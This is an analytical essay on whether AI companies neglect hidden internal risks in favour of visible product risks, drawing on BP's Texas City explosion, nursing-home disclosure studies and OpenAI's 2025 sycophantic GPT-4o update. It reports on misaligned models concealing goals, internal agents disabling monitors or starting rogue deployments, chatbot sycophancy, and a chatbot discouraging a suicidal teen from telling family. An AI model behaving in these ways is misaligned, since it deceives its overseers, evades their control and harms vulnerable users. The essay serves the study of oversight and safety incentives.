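# Do AI companies address visible risks before hidden ones?

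## What visibility bias means and how it could be detected

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI models, and each spends staff time, money and computing power on preventing harm. Some of that effort goes into the products people use, such as training a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a weapon. Some goes into dangers inside the company, such as the possibility that a thief copies a model or that an AI system only employees use does damage. When these protections fail, outsiders sometimes find out within hours, sometimes years later and sometimes never.

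Visibility is the chance that people outside the company notice a harm and trace it to the company. Visibility bias means giving a risk more or less effort than its expected harm warrants because of how visible it is. Expected harm is the size of a harm weighted by its probability, so a rare disaster can outweigh a common nuisance. A company that works hardest on its most visible risks shows no bias if those risks also have the highest expected harm.

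Public outputs pose the more familiar risk. For example, a chatbot can give a customer wrong advice about mixing medicines, making the customer ill. Companies reduce such harm with safeguards, which are measures around a model that block or flag harmful use, such as a classifier that checks users' messages and the model's replies. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before or without releasing it. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of this work. An agent with permission to edit the company's code might switch off a monitoring tool that slows it down.

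An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, will do harm. For example, an engineer might use an unrestricted model to plan a fraud. Weight theft is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a foreign spy agency that obtains the file has the model without the company's safeguards.

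External risks, such as harm from public outputs, arise from products that the public or customers use. Internal risks arise inside the company or at its contractors, from internal deployment, testing, insider access or theft, including theft of model weights.

### External is not the same as visible

Writers on the subject often use "external" to mean "visible" and "internal" to mean "hidden". Kwon and Casper (2026) come close to this in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They point out that a product on the market produces user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, while internal use produces none of these and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. This is surely right as a tendency, but it has exceptions in both directions.

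A person in distress may get harmful advice in a private chat and never tell anyone. That harm is external, but nobody else outside the company sees it. Harm that begins inside the company can, however, be visible to outsiders. In an evaluation run, a model is tested on a set task, often before release and with some safeguards off. If the model breaks out of the test and into another firm's computers, as happened in 2026, that firm may well notice.

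| | Outsiders are likely to notice | Outsiders are unlikely to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **External risk** | A chatbot insults a user, who posts a screenshot | A chatbot gives harmful advice in a private chat |
| **Internal risk** | A model under test breaks into another firm, which detects the intrusion | An employee quietly copies model weights, or an internal agent disables a monitor |

Visibility is a matter of degree, and a harm can move between the columns. A private chat becomes visible when a family finds it and sues, as does a theft when prosecutors bring charges. People can also notice a harm without being able to trace it. The victim of an online fraud knows about the lost money but rarely learns which company's model wrote the message.

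Only the comparison between columns is directly relevant to visibility bias. A company could be at fault for neglecting internal risks without having this bias, for example if it neglects them because its safety staff came from product teams and know products best.

### Why risks inside the company matter

The neglect of internal risks is worth studying mainly if those risks are large. In April 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the fullest early case that they are, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the fact that developers have their most advanced systems before anyone else can use them. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-4 in house for six months before release.

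The system may run with fewer restraints inside the company. Researchers work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including ones the public version would refuse. The system may also have far wider permissions, such as access to large amounts of computing power or the right to change the code used to build the next model. Stix and colleagues suppose that such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that it conceals this. If the company uses the system to build its successors, they could inherit the misalignment without staff suspecting it. Stix and colleagues conclude that internal deployment could carry greater risks than the systems companies have released so far.

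Stix and colleagues also give a reason to expect less protection for systems used internally. Safety in a public product improves a company's reputation and makes the product more useful to customers, but they write that these "incentives are weaker for internal deployment". They acknowledge that much of this was conjecture in 2025 because companies had published so little about their internal use.

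METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose, had made a related argument in January 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises the practice of concentrating safety tests just before release. That practice suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on the company's own computers, because someone may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may act on goals nobody gave it. A company can end misuse by customers by taking the model offline, and it can end internal misuse by stopping internal use, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR grants that release testing can prevent many harms, including criminal use of a model by customers, but objects that alternatives such as earlier testing, internal monitoring and protection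 of the weights got much less attention.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the company's efforts to find and stop it.

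The scale of internal deployment has grown too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure of roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The company's own staff, as well as outsiders, could therefore miss some internal harms. Pistillo and colleagues add that all of the year's incidents in which people temporarily lost control of an AI system began in internal deployment.

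Together, these points make it hard to treat internal risks as negligible. But no one in this debate has a trustworthy estimate of how large those risks are relative to the harm from products that hundreds of millions of people use.

### Why visibility might steer effort

Research on organisations and elections suggests several ways that even well-meaning managers could end up favouring the risks that others can see.

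One way visibility bias could arise is through managers' attention. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) argued that what a firm does depends on the few issues its decision-makers attend to. He argued that which issues those are depends largely on the situation the decision-makers are in, which is shaped by the firm's rules, resources and relationships. To show how strongly a situation directs attention, he cites field experiments by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less where a single piece of litter already lay on the ground than where the ground was clean, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. One conspicuous failure at an AI company might direct its managers' attention in a similar way.

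However, limited attention alone predicts only that a company will neglect something. It predicts neglect of hidden risks if complaints from users and journalists reach senior leaders faster than the security team's concerns. A company whose head of security briefs the chief executive every week would attend to the risk of theft regardless of news coverage.

Visibility bias can also arise from how organizations give credit. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), whose title quotes an engineer at a car company, draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. Workers under pressure to produce can skip maintenance and training, which raises output at once, while machines and skills decay only later. Managers see the gain and mistake it for the result of harder work. In one of the article's invented examples,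 pressure yields six extra hours of work per person each week, but two come from extra effort and four from skipped improvement work, so managers overestimate the effect of their pressure threefold. When the neglected process breaks down, the person who rescues it wins praise and promotion, and firms gradually fill their senior ranks with such people. The case studies concern output and quality rather than catastrophic risk, but someone who prevents a theft also has no event to point to.

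The best figures come from disaster policy. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined county-level results from the American presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparation. Yet each dollar spent on preparation reduced damage by about $7 within a single four-year election cycle, and by about $15 counting later years, discounted for interest and for wear on flood defences and similar projects.

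Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, which works out at about $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, so a president seeking re-election had little reason to fund it.

Healy and Malhotra list observability as only one of several possible reasons why voters reward relief more than prevention. Voters did not respond even to the largest preparedness projects, which should have been the easiest to see, although the study had no measure of press coverage. Voters also rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, and not relief for whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris. This suggests that they were rewarding money they received themselves.

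Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their large national surveys, big majorities of Americans wanted more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief, though supporting spending in a survey takes less commitment than voting for it. Ballot measures to fund prevention also passed as often as other measures did. They raise the possibility that voters don't hear about prevention, since relief follows a newsworthy event and prevention does not. If that is right, visibility matters more than Healy and Malhotra's own tests implied, because the public would reward prevention if it could see it.

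An AI company also differs from a president in having a private motive to guard against theft of its model weights, which weakens the analogy. The weights are among its most valuable property, and a competitor that copied them would hurt the company even if the public never found out. But the company would not fully bear the harm that the thief then does to other people.

### Three explanations for a lopsided split

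A company might appear to put far more effort into visible risks than into hidden ones for three reasons. Under the bias explanation, it puts more effort into visible risks than they warrant because outsiders can see them. Under the proportion explanation, its effort follows expected harm, which until recently came mostly from released products. Under the disclosure explanation, it works on internal risks but publishes little of that work, so outsiders undercount it. All three can be partly true of the same company.

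A small example shows how alike they can look from outside. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers describe no real company.

A company faces two risks and has 100 units of effort to divide between them, e₁ for the visible risk and e₂ for the hidden one. The visible risk causes a loss of K₁/e₁ and the hidden risk a loss of K₂/e₂, so doubling the effort on either risk halves its loss. K stands for how dangerous the risk is to begin with. The company doesn't feel the whole of each loss. It feels a share s, through lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, and the rest falls on other people. It therefore picks the split that minimises

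s₁K₁/e₁ + s₂K₂/e₂, with e₁ + e₂ = 100.

It will keep moving effort from one risk to the other until the last unit reduces the felt loss equally on both sides, which happens when s₁K₁/e₁² = s₂K₂/e₂². Rearranging gives

e₁/e₂ = √(s₁K₁ / s₂K₂).

Suppose the two risks are equally dangerous, with K = 300 for each, and the company feels 0.9 of the visible loss and 0.1 of the hidden one. The ratio under the root is 9, and its square root is 3, so the company splits its effort 75 to 25. The total loss is 300/75 + 300/25 = 4 + 12 = 16. An even split would have given 6 + 6 = 12, so the bias raises the total loss by a third, and all of the increase comes from the hidden risk.

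If the company instead weighs both losses equally, but the visible risk is nine times as dangerous (K₁ = 900 and K₂ = 100), the root is again 3 and the split is again 75 to 25. This split now gives the lowest possible loss, 12 + 4 = 16, compared with 18 + 2 = 20 for an even split.

Uneven disclosure can produce the same three-to-one ratio. Suppose the two risks are equal and an unbiased company spends 50 units of effort on each. If it publishes all its work on the visible risk but only a third of its work on the hidden one, outsiders will count 50 units against about 17.

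| Explanation | Danger, K₁ to K₂ | Shares felt | True split | Split outsiders see | Best split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 1 to 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 75 to 25 | 75 to 25 | 50 to 50 |
| Proportion | 9 to 1 | equal | 75 to 25 | 75 to 25 | 75 to 25 |
| Disclosure | 1 to 1 | equal | 50 to 50 | 75 to 25 | 50 to 50 |

A lopsided split therefore does not prove bias. It can also reflect a mixture of bias and a real difference in danger. If the visible risk is three times as dangerous as the hidden one and the company also weighs losses from it three times as heavily, the split is 75 to 25, when the best would be about 63 to 37. These figures assume that doubling effort halves the loss, which may not hold for real risks, but the ambiguity would remain under a different relationship between effort and loss.

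### What would tell them apart

The explanations do make different predictions about what one more unit of effort would achieve. In the biased case above, an extra unit spent on the hidden risk would prevent about nine times as much loss as one spent on the visible risk. In the proportionate case, both would prevent the same amount. Healy and Malhotra's $15 estimate is an attempt to measure this kind of return, but they warn that it is an average over all preparedness projects, so the next project might return less.

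Outsiders lack even the raw figures for AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

Timing is easier to observe. Kwon and Casper remark that companies often make real improvements once a problem with a released product becomes visible. If the bias explanation is right, effort should jump when outsiders learn of a risk, even if the danger has not changed. If the proportion explanation is right, effort should rise as the danger rises, for instance as internal agents become more capable, even without a scandal. But companies usually learn something from a public incident too. Managers who tighten security after a break-in may be protecting their reputation, or they may have just learned that the risk was bigger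 than they thought. The case for bias is much stronger if records show that the company already knew about the problem and acted only once the public knew. It is also stronger if the same danger could reach the world by two routes and the company guarded the public one better, provided the hidden route was about as dangerous.

A company would provide evidence against bias if it put substantial resources into a risk that outsiders were unlikely to notice, and started before anyone outside was asking for the work. That evidence would be weaker if the company announced the work, because the announcement would make it visible and might earn the company credit.

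If the disclosure explanation is right, outsiders who see inside a company through a court case, a leak or an invited assessment will find substantial work that it never published. Companies have a good reason not to publish some of this work, since METR itself accepts that openness about a model can reduce security. Independent checks are also limited. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), external reviewers still largely do not examine the risks of using a model internally before release.

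METR's 2026 assessment was a partial exception, but its terms limit what it can show about any one company. Participants could withdraw silently any time before they approved the release of their non-public information, and they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings, and that it tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies.

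## An oil refinery and nursing homes: evidence from outside AI

Outsiders have seldom seen enough of an AI company's work to compare how much effort it puts into a risk with how dangerous that risk is. There is better evidence from two older industries. Investigators examined the records of an oil refinery after an explosion there, and economists studied American nursing homes after a government policy changed what the public could see of their care.

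### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that made high-octane ingredients for petrol. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), found that the workers pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge covered only about the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control screen showed about 8 feet, and a backup alarm failed to sound.

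The tower overflowed into a pipe, and the pressure opened three relief valves. Liquid shot out of a vent stack that neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, had connected to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. The vapour cloud caught fire at 1:20 p.m., most likely from an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the vent system. It injured another 180 people and cost more than $1.5 billion. The authorities told 43,000 residents to stay indoors.

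At the CSB's urging, BP also appointed a panel of outsiders under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, examined how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries. BP instructed the panel not to assign blame for the accident, so its findings concern the company's habits more than the events of that day.

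### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. The protections are fairly simple, such as a guard on a machine or training to recognise a hazard. Process safety concerns releases of dangerous materials or energy, such as leaks, fires and explosions. It depends on many protections working together, including sound design, inspections, alarms and well-trained operators. Process accidents are rare, but one can kill many people, including people living nearby.

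Personal safety is much easier to measure than process safety. American employers must report injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator. The usual measure is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 people. Process safety had no equally accepted measure. The Baker Panel adds that past process accidents do little to predict the next one, because they are infrequent and often have unrelated causes. It therefore recommends also tracking warning signs, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection.

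### How a good injury rate reassured managers

BP's injury rates were better than the industry average and kept improving. In July 2004, managers at Texas City told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site's injury rate was its "best ever". Process safety was getting worse over the same period. CSB reports that leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of listed process safety problems that the refinery fixed on time fell from 95 to 79 per cent. It ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was fit to run.

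People at the refinery knew something was wrong. Consultants who surveyed the staff in late 2004 found an unusual fear of catastrophe. Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about a major accident. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

In February 2005, refinery managers told two of BP's vice-presidents about the survey's main findings, the previous year's three deaths and the backlog of process safety repairs. The vice-president for health and safety in refining later told investigators that the executives had considered intervening further but had not, because personal injury rates had improved. This is the most direct evidence that relying on the injury rate did harm, since executives took its improvement as a reason to discount worse news.

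The Baker Panel found the same error throughout BP's refining business. Executives took falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which created "a false sense of confidence". They had also authorised several process safety projects, including a company-wide standard in 2001, and apparently thought these were enough. So BP did some work on the less visible danger, but investigators who could see inside the company still judged that work inadequate, which counts against a disclosure explanation of this case.

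### Was this visibility bias?

The Baker Panel gives two reasons for BP's focus on personal safety. Injury statistics were the ones that regulators and competitors looked at, which fits the bias explanation. Driving was also by far the most common cause of death in BP's operations, accounting for 70 per cent of employee and contractor deaths in 2003. This fits the proportion explanation. The panel objected that BP worked on personal safety almost to the exclusion of process safety, not that it worked on personal safety at all.

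BP's leaders also told refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent in 1999 and set Texas City a similar target for 2005. The site's manager got less than half of the 2005 cut reversed. Cuts that large could have damaged process safety even if everyone had understood the danger. But cost-cutting can't be the whole explanation, because in 2004 the refinery greatly expanded the budget of a programme in which staff watched one another work and pointed out unsafe behaviour. The programme produced 48,000 observations that year, though CSB found that it did not typically cover process safety.

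It is also unclear whether Texas City counts as a hidden risk, because outsiders could not see the danger building up but could easily see the explosion. The case is therefore better evidence for a closely related bias towards addressing risks that produce a regular count over those that produce nothing countable until a disaster. A risk such as the secret copying of model weights is a harder case still, because outsiders may never learn of the harm either.

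OSHA, the regulator, also focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and the CSB concluded that this drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents. In the years before the explosion, OSHA inspected Texas City several times, mostly after deaths, without identifying the likelihood of a disaster.

### Why effort follows the measured task

The refinery's bonuses encouraged the same priorities as its statistics. Cost targets made up half of the bonus plan and safety a tenth. In 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the injury rate. A well-known economic model predicts the effects of such a plan.

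Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Their running example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher may put less effort into encouraging those.

Suppose a worker puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one it can't. The effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂), for example in fatigue. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance, which equals t₁ plus some random error. The worker will increase each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

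α = C₁(t₁, t₂) and 0 = C₂(t₁, t₂).

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a little more t₁ and a little more t₂. The zero means that the second task earns no bonus, but people in this model will still do some work without one, because they like working up to a point.

Now let the employer raise the bonus slightly. Differentiating the two conditions gives

dt₁/dα = C₂₂/D and dt₂/dα = −C₁₂/D, where D = C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂².

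C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. Both are positive, and so is D, so a bigger bonus always increases effort on the measured task. The effect on the unmeasured task depends on C₁₂, which describes how doing more of one task changes how tiring it is to do more of the other. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and effort on the unmeasured task falls. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and effort on both tasks rises.

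For example, suppose C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, so that D is 0.75. Raising the bonus by 3 then adds 4 units of effort to the measured task and removes 2 from the unmeasured one. If C₁₂ is −0.5 instead, the same increase adds 4 units to the measured task and 2 to the unmeasured one.

An employer who understands this will choose the bonus with both tasks in mind. The best choice, when the worker does some of each, is

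α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The top line is the value of extra measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. The bottom line reduces the bonus when measurement is noisy (σ² is the variance of the error) and the worker dislikes risk (r), because the employer has to pay such a worker more to accept an uncertain bonus. In the example with C₁₂ at 0.5, each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort. If B₂ is more than twice B₁, the best bonus is negative, so the employer would do better to discourage the measured task than to reward it.

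In the extreme case, the worker cares how much total effort the job takes but not how it is divided between the two tasks. Any bonus on one task then drives effort on the other to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely reward finishing on time. A homeowner can check the completion date but not the builder's care and attention, so if care is essential, a flat fee is the best contract.

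They also found that, instead of weakening bonuses, an employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A strong reward for the first person then doesn't tempt the second to neglect the harder-to-measure tasks.

### What the model explains about the refinery

A change to the bonus formula at Texas City comes close to a test of this theory. Until 2003 the formula included the share of process safety problems that staff fixed on time. The refinery then dropped that measure from the formula but kept tracking it. The manager in charge of process safety told the CSB that the share had fallen since the change. The theory predicts such a fall if fixing these problems competed with other work. But this is one site over two years, and the budget was under pressure throughout, so the fall may have had other causes.

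The direction of C₁₂ at a refinery isn't obvious. According to the Baker Panel, most personal and process safety accidents stem from poor safety management, so a better-run site might improve on both. But the panel also believed that a good system for personal safety does not guarantee a good one for process safety, and BP's record supports this.

But the model leaves out part of what went wrong at BP. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer knows that results on the measured task say nothing about the other task, and weakens the bonus accordingly. BP's executives thought they could judge process safety by the injury rate. A company could therefore fix its bonus plan and still repeat BP's mistake if its leaders kept taking good results in one area as reassurance about another.

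BP changed its bonuses after the explosion. Texas City resumed using completed process safety work as a bonus measure in 2005, and the other four refineries had adopted it by 2006. This fits the bias explanation, since BP rewarded the work across its refineries only after a public disaster. But executives also learned from the disaster that they had been wrong to rely on injury rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from embarrassment and how much from learning.

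### What nursing homes did when some scores became public

From 2002, a federal policy called the Nursing Home Quality Initiative required scores to be published for some aspects of nursing home care but not others. This case comes closer than the refinery to isolating the effect of visibility, because publishing a score changes what families can see without making the unpublished aspects of care any less important to residents.

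Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the policy began, scores improved on the published aspects of care and got worse on the unpublished ones. She found no evidence that homes had cut spending on staff or other inputs to quality, so they seem to have shifted effort towards the published aspects rather than reduced it overall. This makes the evidence easier to interpret than the Texas City case, where budget cuts are another possible explanation. Lu also found that demand became sensitive to changes in the published scores, which gave homes a commercial reason to favour them.

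The profit motive does not seem to be necessary for this shift. Studying the same policy, Lu found in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* that nonprofit homes responded as strongly as commercial ones, improving on the disclosed aspects of care and getting worse on those with less disclosure. Nonprofits also need residents and a good reputation, so a charitable mission may offer little protection.

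These findings show that visibility can shift effort, but not that it shifted effort to the wrong place. If homes had been neglecting the published aspects of care before 2002, the shift may have corrected an imbalance. Lu concludes only that firms may rearrange their effort in response to disclosure "without necessarily increasing overall quality".

Homes can also improve their scores without improving care. In testimony to the US Senate, Lu (2023) warned that providers may choose patients who will improve their results. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of ratings in the industry, presents no direct evidence of false reporting by homes but describes it as a strong possibility. To the extent that homes improved their scores in these ways, the gains in published measures exaggerate how much effort homes really shifted. The decline in unpublished measures is harder to explain this way, because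 homes had little reason to make those look worse.

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) found more favourable results than Lu on measures of care that nursing homes did not have to publish. The theory allows for both outcomes, because C₁₂ can differ from one kind of care to another. If nurses spend more time on a published measure such as pain relief, they may have less time to talk with residents. But if a home responds to publication by hiring a better head nurse, all its care may improve. Studies of different unpublished measures or groups of patients could therefore disagree without either being wrong. An average can also hide the fact that some homes improved while others got worse.

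The timing of scrutiny matters as well as its subject. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, studied how nursing homes behave around a central government inspection. Homes responded strongly in several core areas of care, but nearly all of the response disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. The danger to residents is very unlikely to have risen and fallen with the inspectors' visit, so this is good evidence that observation was driving the effort. The inspections were still somewhat useful, because the ratings predicted which homes were better than others, even though they overstated how good the homes normally were.

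### What carries over to AI companies

Executives at an AI company could easily make the same mistake as BP's. If a chatbot rarely gives harmful answers, that is evidence that the product's safeguards work, but not that the model weights are secure or that agents inside the company are behaving as they should, because those depend on other protections. An executive who sees the rate of harmful answers fall every month might still feel reassured about all three.

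Work on products takes effort away from internal risks if both need the same engineers, computing power or attention from senior leaders. It can also help with internal risks if, say, a classifier developed for customers' conversations also works on internal agents' transcripts. Protecting the weights from theft probably benefits less from product work than monitoring internal agents does, so visibility bias would do more damage to weight security. Many companies could also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy by giving security to a separate team. That keeps the team's members working on security, but someone above them still decides how large the team is.

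BP had much more evidence of danger before the Texas City disaster than AI companies have now. The refinery had decades of accidents, including 23 deaths in the 30 years before 2005, and its rising number of leaks showed that safety was getting worse. Engineers also knew what a safe refinery looked like, so investigators could say with some confidence that BP had done too little. AI companies have used powerful agents internally for only a few years. Nobody has a comparable record for models that sabotage their developers' work, so it is much harder to tell whether a company is neglecting the risk or has reasonably judged it to be small.

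AI companies can still track warning signs, as the Baker Panel advised refineries to do. These could include the share of flagged agent transcripts that people read and the number of overdue security repairs. The panel cautions that such measures never predict perfectly, since equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date. A company that rewarded staff only for these numbers would also recreate the nursing home problem.

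The nursing home results apply less directly to AI companies, because homes knew exactly which scores the public would see. An AI company's visible risks depend on what users post, what journalists investigate and what outside groups choose to score, all of which can change within months. The company may respond to this uncertainty by guarding against a wider range of risks, or by focusing on whichever problem is in the news. Nursing homes also had customers who responded to published scores. If the businesses and individuals who buy AI services take little notice of safety ratings, AI companies will have less commercial reason than nursing homes did to prioritize visible risks, and more of the pressure to do so will have to come from lawsuits, regulators and the press.

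## A visible failure: the flattering GPT-4o update and the lawsuits over chatbot harm

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered people so heavily that users mocked it in public. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In the same months, some users were becoming delusional or talking about suicide in private chats, and OpenAI took much longer to act on that. The two problems make a useful comparison because they arose in the same product at about the same time but differed greatly in visibility. Both are external risks, though, so they can't show whether OpenAI neglected internal ones.

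### The April update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such a model by scoring its replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to favour agreeable replies. OpenAI thinks that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or endorse whatever they say.

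The update looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version while others keep the old one. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because test users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

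Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Four employees also said that people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, a measure that had become important to the product team.

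OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Two days later, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the fault "a big story" and said that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

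The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, announced changes to the release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. OpenAI had mostly used its tests for deception to track progress.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process, and testers' impressions would count for more.
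- Volunteers would try some models before general release.
- OpenAI would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The rollback did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

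### Harm in private conversations

In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore could not see how common such conversations were.

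OpenAI did know about the danger. In about 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, found that an earlier model sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this could be partly because people who were already struggling used ChatGPT more. This research counts against the bias explanation, because OpenAI studied a largely hidden harm before it caused a scandal. However, OpenAI had still not made emotional reliance part of its release tests by April 2025.

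The problem became widely known in June 2025, when the New York Times reported on users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged (Longreads, 2025). That month, OpenAI's head of safety systems told colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users, so some of this work may have begun before the article. In August the company released GPT-5, a new default model that validated users less and challenged delusional thinking.

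### The Raine lawsuit and parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. He died about two weeks before the flattering update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

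On 26 August, his parents filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that the company could have detected and stopped the conversations with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI did more to prevent a harm that well-funded copyright holders would notice than one hidden in a teenager's chats.

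OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In its answer to the court, the company attributed it to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, among other things, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. It also argued that he had ignored several suggestions to seek help. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the full transcripts. Because they were filed under seal, outsiders can't check whether the quotes were selective.

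In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls "soon". A week later, it previewed further changes for the next 120 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

OpenAI released the controls on 29 September. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that linking a parent's and a teenager's accounts automatically reduces graphic content and sexual or violent roleplay. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. When software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parent if they see signs of acute distress. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but the parent then gets a notice. Teenagers who never link their accounts get none of these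 protections.

### How many users are in distress

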